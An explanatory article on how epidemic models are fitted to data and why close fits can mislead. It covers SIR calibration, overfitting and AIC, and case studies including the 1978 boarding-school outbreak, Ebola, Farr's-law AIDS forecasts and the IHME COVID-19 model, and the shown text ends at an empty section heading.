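# Curve-fitting, overfitting and failed predictions in epidemic modelling

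## What epidemic models are and how they are fitted to data

An epidemic model is a mathematical description of how infections, cases or deaths in a population change over time. Epidemiologists use such models to summarise outbreaks, estimate how fast a disease spreads, forecast demand for hospital beds and compare possible responses. More than a century ago, Ronald Ross, who won a Nobel Prize in 1902 for showing that mosquitoes transmit malaria, built some of the first models to work out what reducing mosquito numbers would achieve. In 1927 William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published the paper on which most later models are based. Governments in Britain and France relied heavily on models of this kind when they decided on lockdowns in the spring of 2020.

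Nearly every epidemic model contains numbers that nobody can measure directly. Modellers choose these numbers so that the model's curve closely matches the recorded one. A close match looks like evidence that the model describes the epidemic correctly. The strength of that evidence depends on the kind of model and what it is used for.

### The SIR model

The simplest model of transmission divides a population into three groups. S is the fraction still susceptible to infection, I the fraction now infectious, and R the fraction removed, meaning recovered and immune, or dead. The three always add up to one, and they change according to three equations:

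dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

The left side of each line is the rate at which that fraction changes. Infection requires contact between a susceptible person and an infectious one, so new infections occur in proportion to the product SI. The transmission rate β is the number of contacts a person has per day multiplied by the chance that a contact passes on the infection. New infections therefore occur at the rate βSI, which is subtracted in the first line and added in the second. People stop being infectious at the rate γ, which is one divided by the average infectious period. If that period is five days, γ is 0.2 per day.

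At the start of an epidemic, when almost everyone is susceptible, one infectious person infects about β others per day for 1/γ days. The total, β/γ, is the basic reproduction number, R0. As people become immune, the average number that each infectious person infects falls to Rt = R0 × S, the reproduction number at time t. If people also change their behaviour, β varies over time and Rt becomes β(t)S/γ. Infections rise while Rt is above one and fall while it is below.

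With β and γ constant, Rt reaches one when S has shrunk to 1/R0. The fraction infected by then, 1 − 1/R0, is the herd immunity threshold, which is one half when R0 is 2. The epidemic continues past this point because many people are still infectious, though each infects fewer than one other person on average.

How far it runs on follows from the equations. Dividing the first by the third gives dS/dR = −R0S, so S shrinks exponentially as R grows. At the end nobody is infectious, R equals 1 − S, and the fraction that has escaped, S∞, satisfies

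S∞ = e^(−R0(1 − S∞)).

Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025), in *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases*, interpret this equation as a consistency condition. The left side is the share of people who escape infection, and the right side is the chance that one person escapes infection in an outbreak of that size. The share infected, 1 − S∞, is the final size of the epidemic and depends only on R0.

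The gap between threshold and final size, called the overshoot, can be large. Nguyen, Ozbay and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model*, proved that it is largest at an R0 of about 2.15, where about 54 per cent of the population have caught the disease by the epidemic's peak and a further 30 per cent catch it afterwards. For the first COVID-19 wave in Manaus, Brazil, the model gave an overshoot of 29 per cent and antibody data gave 30. The agreement is close, but it concerns one number, and the comparison required them to treat the epidemic as practically unmitigated, choose a date on which the wave ended and rely on a correction for fading antibodies. They call the analysis rudimentary.

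The SIR equations hold only under strong assumptions: everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else, immunity lasts, people become infectious as soon as they are infected, and neither behaviour nor the virus changes. Kermack and McKendrick's own model was more general because it let infectiousness vary with the time since infection. Diekmann and colleagues complain that later writers often credit the 1927 paper with only the SIR model. The formulas for the threshold and the final size still hold in the general version, but the number of infectious people need not peak exactly at the threshold.

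### Mechanistic and descriptive models

SIR is a mechanistic model, meaning that it represents how infection passes between people and derives the epidemic curve from that. Modellers extend it by adding compartments, such as one for people who are infected but not yet infectious (the SEIR model), or by splitting the population into age groups with different contact rates. These compartmental models track groups, whereas individual-based (or agent-based) models simulate each person separately, with a household, a job and habits. *Epidemiological models and COVID-19* (Iranzo and Pérez-González, 2021) describes a French individual-based model that Nicolas Hoertel and collaborators built in spring 2020 to study the end of the first lockdown. It had 500,000 simulated people and 194 parameters, 140 of them for individual characteristics, 33 for social contacts and 21 for the virus. Most of the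 values came from statistics and earlier studies. The team had to assume values for some social habits, such as how often people met friends, because there were no data. The risk of contamination and the share of undiagnosed cases were almost unknown, so the team estimated them by matching the model's output to the epidemic so far.

A descriptive model leaves transmission out. It fits a curve or a statistical pattern to the counts and extends it. A common choice for cumulative cases is the logistic curve,

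C(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))),

where K is the final total, r the early growth rate and m the day on which the count reaches half of K. The Gompertz curve has a similar S shape but is lopsided, with a quicker rise and a longer tail. Because nothing in these formulas refers to how a disease spreads, the same ones can serve for any disease. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* applies one family of growth curves to mpox, COVID-19 and Ebola, which spread in quite different ways. Time-series models belong here too; they predict the next value from previous values and previous errors. So do most machine-learning forecasts. Huang and Morris (2025), in *Infectious Disease Modeling*, mention neural networks that learn from past infection rates, people's movements, the weather and social media.

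The same formula can appear in either kind of model. If nobody recovers (γ = 0), the SIR equations reduce to dI/dt = βI(1 − I), whose solution is a logistic curve. A modeller who derives the curve this way makes a claim about transmission, but a modeller can also choose it just because the counts look S-shaped, without making any such claim.

Some models fall in between. One widely used method estimates Rt by dividing today's new infections by a weighted sum of recent ones, where the weights reflect how infectious people are on each day after infection. Suppose infectiousness is split evenly over two days, and the last two days brought 40 and 60 new infections. The weighted sum is 50, so 75 new infections today would give an Rt of 1.5. The method uses a little biology, but it doesn't explain why Rt has the value it has.

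In 2020, models with apparently conflicting results filled the news. Holmdahl and Buckee (2020), in *Wrong but Useful*, explained to doctors that many of these models had been built for different purposes. Descriptive models, which they call forecasting models, can give hospitals estimates for the next week or few weeks, but are generally a poor guide to when an epidemic will peak, whether it will return or how well an intervention works. Their example is the original model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle, which took the shape of the curve from outbreaks in China and Italy and applied it elsewhere. Mechanistic models suit longer horizons and "what if" questions, since a modeller can change the contact rate or the duration of immunity and run the simulation again.

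Holmdahl and Buckee also point out that an epidemic in a mechanistic model can die away either because it runs out of susceptible people or because something reduces transmission while most people remain susceptible. The second kind of decline can reverse when contacts resume. A descriptive curve that bends downwards does not distinguish between the two.

### Calibration

Calibration is choosing parameter values so that a model's output matches observed data. For example, a model with one unknown, g, could be fitted to five invented daily counts of 10, 14, 22, 29 and 44 cases. In this model, cases start at 10 and multiply by g each day. A residual is the observed count minus the model's value.

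| Day | Cases | Model, g = 1.40 | Residual | Model, g = 1.445 | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 14 | 14.0 | 0.0 | 14.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 22 | 19.6 | 2.4 | 20.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 29 | 27.4 | 1.6 | 30.2 | −1.2 |
| 4 | 44 | 38.4 | 5.6 | 43.6 | 0.4 |
| Sum of squared residuals | | | 39.4 | | 3.0 |

The least-squares estimate of g is the value with the smallest sum of squared residuals, here about 1.445. Squaring stops positive and negative misses from cancelling and gives more weight to one large miss than to several small ones. The pattern of the residuals matters as well as their size. With g at 1.40, the model is never too high and mostly too low, which is a sign of a systematic error, while at 1.445 the misses fall on both sides.

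The other common method is maximum likelihood. The modeller first assumes a distribution for how counts scatter around the model's values, often the Poisson distribution, which is standard for counts of independent events, and then finds the parameter value that makes the observed counts most probable. For these data it also gives about 1.445. The five counts are only about 1.7 times as probable with g at 1.445 as with g at 1.40, so they are weak evidence for one value over the other.

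Least squares makes a similar implicit assumption. It is equivalent to maximum likelihood if the errors are normally distributed with the same spread throughout the outbreak. *Forecasting the final disease size* reports that Ebola counts violated this assumption because their scatter was greatest near the peak of the epidemic.

Fitting the full SIR model works the same way, except that a computer solves the equations for each trial pair of β and γ. A standard exercise uses an influenza outbreak at a British boarding school in 1978, where 512 of 763 boys fell ill within two weeks. In *Bayesian workflow for disease transmission modeling in Stan*, Grinsztajn, Semenova and colleagues (2020) fitted the model to the number of boys in bed on each of 14 days. Their Bayesian method combines prior judgements about plausible values with the data and returns a range instead of a single best value. They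 estimated R0 at 3.2, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.7 to 3.9, and the average recovery time at 1.8 days. The fitted curve follows the daily counts reasonably well.

Yet with an R0 of 3.2, the final-size equation predicts that about 95 per cent of the school, some 727 boys, would catch the disease. Even an R0 of 2.7 gives 92 per cent. Only 512 boys fell ill. Infections without symptoms might account for the difference, but the fit assumes that the infectious boys were the boys in bed, so this explanation would contradict one of the assumptions behind the estimate. The outbreak was small, closed, well recorded and about as close to the SIR assumptions as real outbreaks come, but a model that closely matches the daily curve still either gets the total badly wrong or leaves it unclear what "infectious" means.

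Most outbreaks are harder to model because case counts include only detected infections. A modeller has to assume what share of infections are reported and how long after infection this happens. Holmdahl and Buckee warned in 2020 that models fitted to confirmed COVID-19 cases were unlikely to be reliable, because testing missed many infections and the share it detected varied by place and time. They thought hospital admissions and deaths were safer to use, though these also require assumptions about how they relate to infections.

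### Summary, forecast and explanation

The five invented counts can serve three purposes. "Cases grew by about 44 per cent a day" is a summary of the past. "There will be about 63 cases tomorrow" is a forecast. "Closing the schools would halve the growth" is a claim about an intervention. The fitted g gives the summary directly, and it gives the forecast if growth continues unchanged. It doesn't help with the claim about schools, which needs an explanation of why cases were growing.

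Statisticians have long made this distinction. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, separates descriptive, predictive and explanatory modelling. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, prefer to call the third task counterfactual prediction, because a trial can measure a treatment's effect even if nobody can explain it. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, treat description, prediction and causal inference as mathematically distinct tasks, each with its own target.

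A model that summarises past data well may still forecast badly, because it may have fitted accidents in the data that will not recur. This problem is called overfitting. A model that forecasts well may still fail to predict the effect of an intervention, because a forecast needs only a pattern that persists, and an intervention is an attempt to break the pattern. Hernán and colleagues give the example of heart patients. A previous stay in hospital helps predict which of them will die, but this does not mean that keeping patients out of hospital would save them.

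A correct explanation doesn't ensure good forecasts either. Shmueli splits the expected error of a prediction into noise that no model can remove, error from a wrong model, and error from estimating the parameters with limited data. A true model with many parameters can have so much estimation error that a simpler, false model predicts better. Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues build mechanistic models for American health departments. In *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* (2025), they call these models "notoriously poor at forecasting" because real conditions soon depart from the ones assumed.

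A mechanistic model does not automatically support claims about interventions. Lowering β by 30 per cent in the SIR equations flattens the curve, but the claim that closing schools lowers β by 30 per cent needs separate evidence. *Three questions to ask before using model outputs for decision support* makes this point about the simple models of early 2020, which showed the effect of a lower R0 but could not show how far social distancing would lower it.

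### Forecasts, projections and counterfactuals

A forecast predicts what will happen, such as "Between 400 and 600 people will enter hospital next week." A projection describes what would happen if a stated set of assumptions, called a scenario, held. For example, "If contacts stay at their present level, 2,000 people a week will enter hospital by March" is a projection, and it includes no estimate of how likely contacts are to stay at that level.

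Forecasts and projections both rest on assumptions, but they handle uncertainty differently, as Runge, Shea and colleagues explain in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (2024). A forecaster who does not know whether a new variant will spread has to widen the forecast to cover both possibilities. Someone making projections can publish a separate projection for each, without saying how likely each one is. Runge and colleagues note that if the scenarios cover the important possibilities and someone assigns them probabilities, the weighted combination becomes a forecast.

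Modellers do not all use "projection" and "scenario" in the same way. *Redefining pandemic preparedness* describes a workshop at which Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London explained how the modelling group that advised the British government used these terms. For that group, a projection assumes that present conditions continue, and a scenario assumes that they change.

A counterfactual describes what might have happened under a policy or behaviour that did not occur. After the British foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, for example, Neil Ferguson and colleagues used a model to compare the outcome with livestock culling to a possible outcome without it. Farms and veterinarians could report what happened with culling, but no later count can directly check the model's estimate of what would have happened without it.

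## How a closer fit to the past can make predictions worse

The growth model fitted to the five invented counts missed four of them, though never by much more than one case. The polynomial a + bt + ct² + dt³ + et⁴ is more flexible, because its five coefficients can be chosen to fit any five points exactly. Fitted to the counts of 10, 14, 22, 29 and 44, it predicts 90 cases the next day and 204 the day after, while the growth model predicts 63 and 91.

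Any series of counts mixes a signal, which would recur if the same outbreak happened again, with noise, such as a dip when a laboratory closed on Sunday. The fitting procedure has only the combined counts to work with. Each extra coefficient lets the curve bend to follow both signal and noise more closely, which can only shrink the residuals on the recorded days. On later days the noise is different, but the bends that fitted the earlier noise remain and pull the curve away from the signal.

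The polynomial's forecast is sensitive to small changes in the counts. If there had been 30 cases on day 3 instead of 29, its forecast for day 5 would have fallen from 90 to 80, while the growth model's would have risen by less than one case.

### Bias, variance and AIC

The three sources of error that Shmueli distinguishes add up in a simple formula:

expected squared error = σ² + bias² + variance

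Suppose the same outbreak happened many times, with different noise each time, and a modeller refitted the model to each record. The bias is the gap between the average forecast and the true expected count. The variance measures how widely the forecasts scatter around their average. The remaining term, σ², is the variance of the noise in the new count.

The table shows the formula's results for day 5 forecasts, assuming that cases truly grow by 44.5 per cent a day and that the noise has a standard deviation of one case, so σ² is 1.

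| Model | Fitted parameters | Sum of squared residuals | Forecast for day 5 | Bias² | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 35.9 | 49 | 205 | 1.1 | 207 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 4.4 | 59 | 15.2 | 4.6 | 20.8 |
| Cubic | 4 | 2.8 | 65 | 0.8 | 24.2 | 26.0 |
| Quartic | 5 | 0 | 90 | 0.03 | 251 | 252 |
| Growth model | 1 | 3.0 | 63 | 0 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

Each coefficient added to the polynomial shrinks the residuals, but the expected prediction error falls only up to the quadratic and then rises. The straight line predicts badly because it cannot curve. The quartic has almost no bias, and nearly all its error is variance. The growth model predicts better than all the polynomials with only one parameter because it has the right shape, but a modeller facing a real epidemic cannot count on knowing that shape.

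Outside an invented example nobody knows the true curve, so nobody can calculate the bias. In the early 1970s the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate predictive performance from the fitted data alone. His criterion, AIC, is

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the probability of the observed data under the best-fitting version of the model. Lower values are better.

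The 2k corrects for fitting noise. Fitted parameters partly match the noise in the old data, so their ln L on that data is higher than the true values would give, by about k/2 on average. On new data, their ln L is lower than the true values would give, again by about k/2. The ln L from the fit therefore overstates what to expect on new data by about k. Subtracting k from it and multiplying by −2, which is a convention, gives the formula.

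For the five counts with Poisson scatter, ln L is −12.27 for the growth model and −12.21 for the quartic. The AIC is 2 + 24.5 = 26.5 for the growth model and 10 + 24.4 = 34.4 for the quartic. Compared with the growth model, the quartic's perfect fit lowers its AIC by about 0.1, but its four extra parameters raise it by 8.

In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used Akaike's result to explain why scientists should care about simplicity. They argued that a simpler model that fits almost as well as a complicated one will probably predict new data better, though it need not be more likely to be true. Norton (2012), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, calls this quite a revelation, since philosophers had supposed that weighing simplicity took deep insight and could not be left to a mechanical rule.

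The rule assumes that new data will come from the same process as the old, but in an epidemic that process changes whenever people change their behaviour. The rule also assumes plenty of data. Norton notes a corrected version for small data sets with many parameters. This version adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1), where n is the number of observations. With 14 observations, the correction is about 1 for a model with two parameters and 29 for a model with eight.

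### Prediction and accommodation

A theory accommodates an observation if its author used that observation to build it, and predicts an observation that played no part in building it. *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the dispute over whether prediction is better evidence than accommodation back to William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell thought that a theory which correctly predicted something surprising could not have done so by chance. Mill thought such successes impressed only the ignorant. Mill's position has some logic, since a theory fits an observation equally well whichever came first.

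Patrick Maher uses a thought experiment, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to argue that successful predictions support a theory more than a fit to known results does. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results and predicts that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another predicts all hundred results in advance, also ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both now have the same theory about the hundred tosses, but most people would trust the second person more. Maher argues that this is because 99 correct predictions are evidence of a reliable method.

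Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, connect the difference to noise. Suppose one modeller fits a model to the first half of an epidemic and correctly predicts the second half, while another fits a model to the whole epidemic. If the first model had fitted much of the noise in its data, its predictions would probably have gone wrong, so their success is evidence against overfitting. The second model's close fit is not. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation, or fitting a model to data already known, is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. If the second modeller is known to have used a safeguard such as AIC, the first has no special advantage and has learned from only half as much data.

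Data used to form a hypothesis can sometimes be good evidence for it. In an example by the philosopher Colin Howson, someone draws many tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and concludes that the share of black tickets in the urn is close to the share among the draws. The draws both suggested this conclusion and support it strongly, because there is good reason to trust the model of the draws and only the share of black tickets has to be estimated. Data can support a fitted growth rate in the same way if there are independent grounds for thinking that growth is exponential. In most epidemics, though, the form of the model is in doubt.

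A prediction can succeed without showing that the model is good. If a hundred teams publish forecasts, a few will do well by luck. A modeller who keeps revising a model until it predicts the data held back for testing has fitted the model to those data too.

### The boarding-school outbreak

For decades, textbooks have used the 1978 influenza outbreak at a British boarding school to demonstrate the SIR model. In his 2023 talk *An Epidemic Enigma*, Michael Li pointed out that these demonstrations match the number of boys in bed each day but never check the total number of infections the fitted model predicts. The data remain a standard test for new methods, most recently in *Conformalized Physics-Informed Weak Regression for Parameter Estimation in Epidemic Models* (2026).

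In *The 1978 English boarding school influenza outbreak*, Avilov, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to match the 14 daily counts of boys in bed, the daily counts of convalescents and the total of 512 boys who fell ill. They began with the standard SIR and SEIR models. When they assumed that everyone was susceptible at the start, the fitted models infected nearly the whole school, and the root-mean-square errors for the bed counts (the square root of the average squared residual) were 12.3 and 11.1 boys. When they also fitted the number of boys immune at the start, both models could match the total, but the errors rose to 16.5 and 16.0 boys and the modelled outbreak lasted too long.

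The team then built a model that they knew would overfit. It barely restricted how long boys spent in each stage of the illness, so the data determined the pattern. They wrote the main patterns that emerged into a smaller model with eight fitted parameters. In this model most infected boys become infectious at once, while about a third first incubate the virus for exactly 2.98 days. All are infectious for exactly 1.86 days and then go to bed, where they infect nobody. It is a delay model, because its equations depend on infections a fixed time earlier.

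The delay model misses the bed counts by only 3.4 boys and the convalescent counts by 7.1, and it puts the total number of cases at 512. But its account of the outbreak is unusual. Its R0 is 8.14, whereas estimates for pandemic influenza in general populations usually lie between 1 and 4. In the model, about 249 boys are immune from the start, and the virus infects nearly all the others.

Avilov and colleagues give several reasons for taking this seriously. When they dropped the total from the fitting targets, the model still produced 518 cases. When they added random noise to the data and repeated the first stage, nearly all the main features reappeared. A separate method of estimating R0 gave a value between 5 and 10, and boys who live together have far more contact than people in general. The immunity is also conceivable. About 630 boys had received an influenza vaccine the previous October,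 which may have given some cross-protection even though it contained no H1N1 component. The school also divided the boys into separate houses, so some may never have met an infectious boy.

They also say that the model may be "a mild overfitting", that there are too few data to estimate its parameters precisely, and that it can fit reasonably well with very different values, including no immune boys. The best-fitting outbreak begins with 0.04 of an infected boy, which adds to the doubt about the fit. The data are also imprecise, because the original report in the *British Medical Journal* gave the daily numbers only as points on a graph, which later users had to read off. The numbers in *Epidemics models in Networks* (2025) differ from those used for the delay model by up to three boys on some days, so the model's typical error of 3.4 boys is close to the precision of the data.

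The target of 512 is also questionable because it leaves out any infections without symptoms. *Efficient data augmentation for fitting stochastic epidemic models to prevalence data* (2016) estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the school eventually caught the virus. If that is right, the ordinary SIR model predicts nearly the correct total, and a model built to stop at 512 infections is fitted to the wrong one.

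AIC would not have given much warning. If the errors are independent and normal, reducing the error on 14 counts from 12.3 boys to 3.4 lowers −2 ln L by about 36, while each extra parameter adds only 2 to AIC. The small-sample correction would remove much of that advantage. But neither version includes a penalty for the features that the team chose after seeing the flexible model's results on the same data.

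Tverskoi and Rempala (2025), in *Model fit vs. predictive reliability*, tested how the delay model's estimates change with the size of the data set and how well the model predicts the later course of the outbreak. The estimates, especially R0, were highly sensitive to the amount of data, and the model predicted poorly early in the outbreak, when there were few data to fit.

Tverskoi and Rempala instead use a stochastic SIR model. The standard SIR equations are deterministic, so the same parameters always produce the same curve. The stochastic version treats each infection and recovery as a chance event, so its results vary between runs, as real outbreaks would. They fitted the model using approximate Bayesian computation, which simulates outbreaks with many different parameter values and keeps the values whose outbreaks resemble the recorded one. Their model fits the complete record slightly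 less well than the delay model, but its predictions are more stable and more reliable. They reject the claim that SIR-type models cannot capture this outbreak, and conclude that complex models are risky when health officials must act on limited data.

Avilov and colleagues could reply that they wanted to know whether any biologically reasonable model could reproduce the whole record, and never offered a forecasting tool. They describe the result as a candidate that needs testing on bigger data sets, and they see its main merit in its structure rather than its estimates. A poor early forecast does not refute the idea that boys were most infectious before they went to bed, because even a true model can forecast badly from so few data.

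The two teams agree about why the data are difficult. Almost all the infections happened within a few days, so the boys fell ill and recovered at nearly the same time. The bed counts therefore show mainly how long boys stayed in bed, and much less about how the virus spread. A model that describes recovery well can match the counts closely whatever its R0, so 8.14 is a weak estimate even if the fit is good.

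Tverskoi and Rempala knew the entire course of the outbreak when they chose their model, so its success in their comparison is not a prediction in the full sense. A harder test would be to apply both models, unchanged, to another outbreak of the same kind. Avilov and colleagues mention one at the US Air Force Academy, where 3,280 cadets, 76 per cent of the total, fell ill in nine days.

In a later talk, *Modeling for a purpose* (2025), Li argued that models with more realistic mechanisms are better for insight and sparse ones for prediction, and that modellers should check either kind, once calibrated, against independent data before using it to inform policy. Li's sparse model of the school is an SIR model whose parameters vary over time. Avilov and colleagues had considered a varying transmission rate and thought it less plausible over only two weeks. Whether a model is simple is partly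 a matter of judgement, because a model with few compartments can gain a good deal of flexibility from a parameter that changes from day to day.

### Cumulative counts and false precision

The form of the data can also make a fit look better than it is. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–2015, many modellers fitted deterministic models to cumulative counts, the running total of cases since the start. These totals form smooth curves that models follow closely.

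Successive running totals share their errors. The five invented counts give totals of 10, 24, 46, 75 and 119. If a clerk overlooked three cases on day 1, that day's total and every later one would be three too low. Least squares treats each low total as a separate error, although there was only one mistake. If each daily count has an independent error with variance σ², the error in the total after t days has variance tσ², and the errors after s and t days (s < t) have a correlation of √(s/t), which is 0.95 for the ninth and tenth totals. The tenth total adds only one day's information, but least squares gives it the full weight of an independent observation.

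King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, measured the effect with simulated epidemics whose true R0 they knew. They used a stochastic model to generate 500 39-week data sets at each of three levels of reporting noise. They then fitted the corresponding deterministic model to the weekly counts and to the running totals.

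On average the estimates of R0 were about right with either kind of curve, because both grow at a rate that depends on R0. But the fits to running totals greatly underestimated the reporting noise and produced much narrower confidence intervals. These intervals should have contained the true R0 99 per cent of the time, but did so only about 25 per cent of the time.

Published Ebola estimates show the same pattern. According to the review *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, the median interval for R0 was about 85 per cent narrower in 11 models fitted to cumulative counts than in five fitted to counts for separate periods, such as weeks. The models also differed in other ways, so the choice of data may not explain the whole gap. Intervals can also be narrow because modellers treat uncertain quantities as known. *Estimating the Reproduction Number of Ebola Virus (EBOV)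 During the 2014 Outbreak* put R0 in Guinea at 1.51, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.50 to 1.52. It fixed the incubation and infectious periods at values from a 1995 outbreak in Congo, so the interval leaves out any uncertainty about those values.

Deterministic models add a further error to forecasts. In a real outbreak, a chance event such as one infected traveller reaching a new town can change the course of the epidemic, so uncertainty should grow with the length of the forecast. A deterministic model leaves such events out, so its uncertainty grows too slowly. When King and colleagues projected the epidemic in Sierra Leone, a stochastic model fitted to weekly counts gave a much wider range than a deterministic one fitted to running totals. They advise modellers never to fit running totals and to avoid deterministic forecasts. They argue that convenience no longer justifies either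 practice, since their stochastic model was not especially hard or slow to fit.

Using the weekly counts also let them see where their own SEIR model failed. Its simulated epidemics followed the overall trend but varied more from week to week than reported cases in Guinea and Liberia. The model did better for Sierra Leone on this measure, but not under stricter checks. One possible reason is that the model assumes everyone mixes with everyone else, whereas a map of cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone over four consecutive days showed infections flaring up in scattered local hotspots. Restricting movement and coordinating control measures between districts might therefore help, but the model could not have pointed to either measure because it does not include districts.

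## Forecasting by extending a curve

Some descriptive models assume that an epidemic will follow a familiar shape from start to finish. In an 1840 report to the Registrar General of England and Wales, the British statistician William Farr described epidemics as rising and falling along a roughly symmetrical, bell-shaped curve. Many later models make the same assumption, according to *A model for the spread of infectious diseases compatible with case data*.

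### Farr's law and the end of AIDS

To apply Farr's law, a forecaster divides each year's count by the previous year's to get a growth ratio, then divides each growth ratio by the one before it to get a second ratio. On a normal curve the second ratio is a constant below one, so growth slows steadily, stops and turns into decline. The forecaster needs only the latest count, the latest growth ratio and the second ratio.

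In March 1990 Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir of the University of Southern California used this rule in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* to forecast the end of AIDS in the United States. *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan* (Nishiura, 2007) reports that they fitted the annual counts from 1982 to 1987 and got a second ratio of 0.8647. The Globe and Mail's *Experts challenge U.S. report on AIDS forecasting decline* (1990) listed the results: 19,333 cases in 1987, 21,978 in 1988, 21,604 in 1989, 18,363 in 1990 and 921 in 1995. The growth ratio from 1987 to 1988 is 1.137. Multiplying it by 0.8647 gives the next growth ratio, 0.983, and multiplying that by 21,978 gives the figure for 1989. Repeating these steps gives about 920 cases in 1995. Bregman and Langmuir expected about 200,000 cases in all.

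The count passed that total within two years. By the end of 1991, health departments had reported 206,392 cases to the federal Centers for Disease Control (CDC), which published the figure in *The Second 100,000 Cases of Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome*. The rule gives fewer than 8,000 cases for 1993 to 1995, but health departments reported 247,741 between January 1993 and October 1995, according to CDC's *First 500,000 AIDS Cases*. Part of the gap arose because CDC widened its definition of AIDS in late 1987 and again in 1993, but the total had passed 200,000 before the second change. The forecast put the peak in late 1988, whereas CDC later dated it to 1992, with about 78,000 diagnoses that year.

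The curve fitted the six years of data closely. But AIDS appears years after infection with HIV, so the cases of the early 1990s depended largely on infections that had already happened, and the annual AIDS counts gave little information about those infections. Nishiura reports that critics immediately pointed out that the number of people infected with HIV, as estimated from a survey, was about five times the number of AIDS cases in the forecast. Growth had been slowing, but there was no biological reason it had to keep slowing at the same pace. The forecast was also very sensitive to that pace. On the fitted curve, cases grew by 31 per cent from 1986 to 1987. With the same starting growth and a second ratio of 0.95 instead of 0.8647, the peak would have come in 1992.

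The journal printed two critical editorials alongside the paper. Its editor, George Lundberg, told reporters that three "world-class" reviewers had urged publication and that the historical approach might turn out to be right. Bregman thought the findings meant that AIDS strategy needed rethinking. Nishiura concludes that the forecast did little harm to public health because specialists attacked it quickly. But a general policy review described it as a "more conservative estimate", and several later papers cited it as established theory.

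Farr's law was used again in 2020, when *COVID-19 pandemic and Farr's law* forecast that new cases and deaths would fall significantly worldwide by 10 June. The pandemic continued long after that. The paper's forecasting step left out 60 per cent of countries, either for lack of data or because their second ratio was unstable and above one. A second ratio above one means that growth is speeding up, which no bell curve allows, so the method excluded some of the countries whose data contradicted it.

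### The IHME model

On 26 March 2020 the IHME, the Seattle institute whose first COVID-19 model Holmdahl and Buckee used as their example of a descriptive model, released forecasts of deaths and hospital demand for every American state. White House officials were citing them at press briefings within days. The model's curve for cumulative deaths per head was

D(t) = (p/2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))],

where p is the final total, β the day on which daily deaths peak and α sets how steeply the curve rises. The error function, erf, gives the running total of a normal curve. Daily deaths are the slope of D:

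d(t) = (pα/√π) × e^(−α²(t − β)²)

This formula depends on time only through the square of t − β, so daily deaths ten days after the peak must equal those ten days before it, and exactly half of all deaths come after the peak. As in Farr's law, a fast rise guarantees an equally fast fall.

Real transmission has no such symmetry. Suppose each generation of infections takes five days. With a reproduction number of 3, infections double about every three days. If a lockdown then lowers the reproduction number to 0.9, infections halve only about every 33 days. Deaths would also rise quickly and fall slowly, a few weeks later.

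In March most states were still far from their peak, so their own data could not determine p or β, and the IHME team used data from places further ahead. The first version used Wuhan, the only place with a complete first wave, to estimate how the timing of social distancing affected the date of the peak and the final death rate. By late April, as *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) explains, the team had 13 places where deaths had peaked: Wuhan, six Italian regions, four Spanish ones and two counties in Washington State. The team assumed that states that had not yet closed schools and businesses would do so within three weeks. It chose the error function over other S-shaped curves solely because it fitted past data better.

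In *Caution Warranted*, published in mid-April, Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) objected that the model had no epidemiological basis and might repeat "the fallacy of Farr's law", since many different curves fit the early part of an epidemic equally well. They also doubted that the borrowed curves were typical, because China had imposed harsher restrictions than other countries, after only 17 known deaths, and the places that flattened their curves first were by definition the ones that had controlled the virus soonest. The model assumed that distancing worked equally well everywhere and would stay effective, so it did not allow for a second wave after restrictions eased.

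Jewell and colleagues considered the uncertainty intervals too narrow even though they looked wide. On 27 March, for example, the model forecast 10,243 deaths in New York, with a range from 5,167 to 26,444. Three days later the central forecast had risen to 15,546, but the range had narrowed by a third, to between 8,016 and 22,255. Findl and Suárez (2021) report in *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* that 31,125 people had died there by 22 June, more than either upper limit.

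More data narrow the interval by helping to pin down the parameters of an assumed curve, but they do not reduce the chance that the curve has the wrong shape, which the interval left out. The central forecast jumped by half in three days, which was a reason to widen the range. The curve's symmetry also made the intervals for daily deaths shrink in the later months. Every normal curve drops almost to zero soon after its peak, whatever its parameters, so all the model's possible forecasts converged near zero. The first version forecast fewer than ten deaths a day nationwide by the first week of June.

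Converting deaths into hospital beds produced more false precision. The April version put peak demand in the European Economic Area at 120,080 beds, with an interval from 119,183 to 121,107, less than one per cent either way. The team's conversion assumed, among other things, that surviving patients outside intensive care stay in hospital for eight days. An interval that narrow cannot account for much uncertainty about the length of stay.

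### How the first forecasts did

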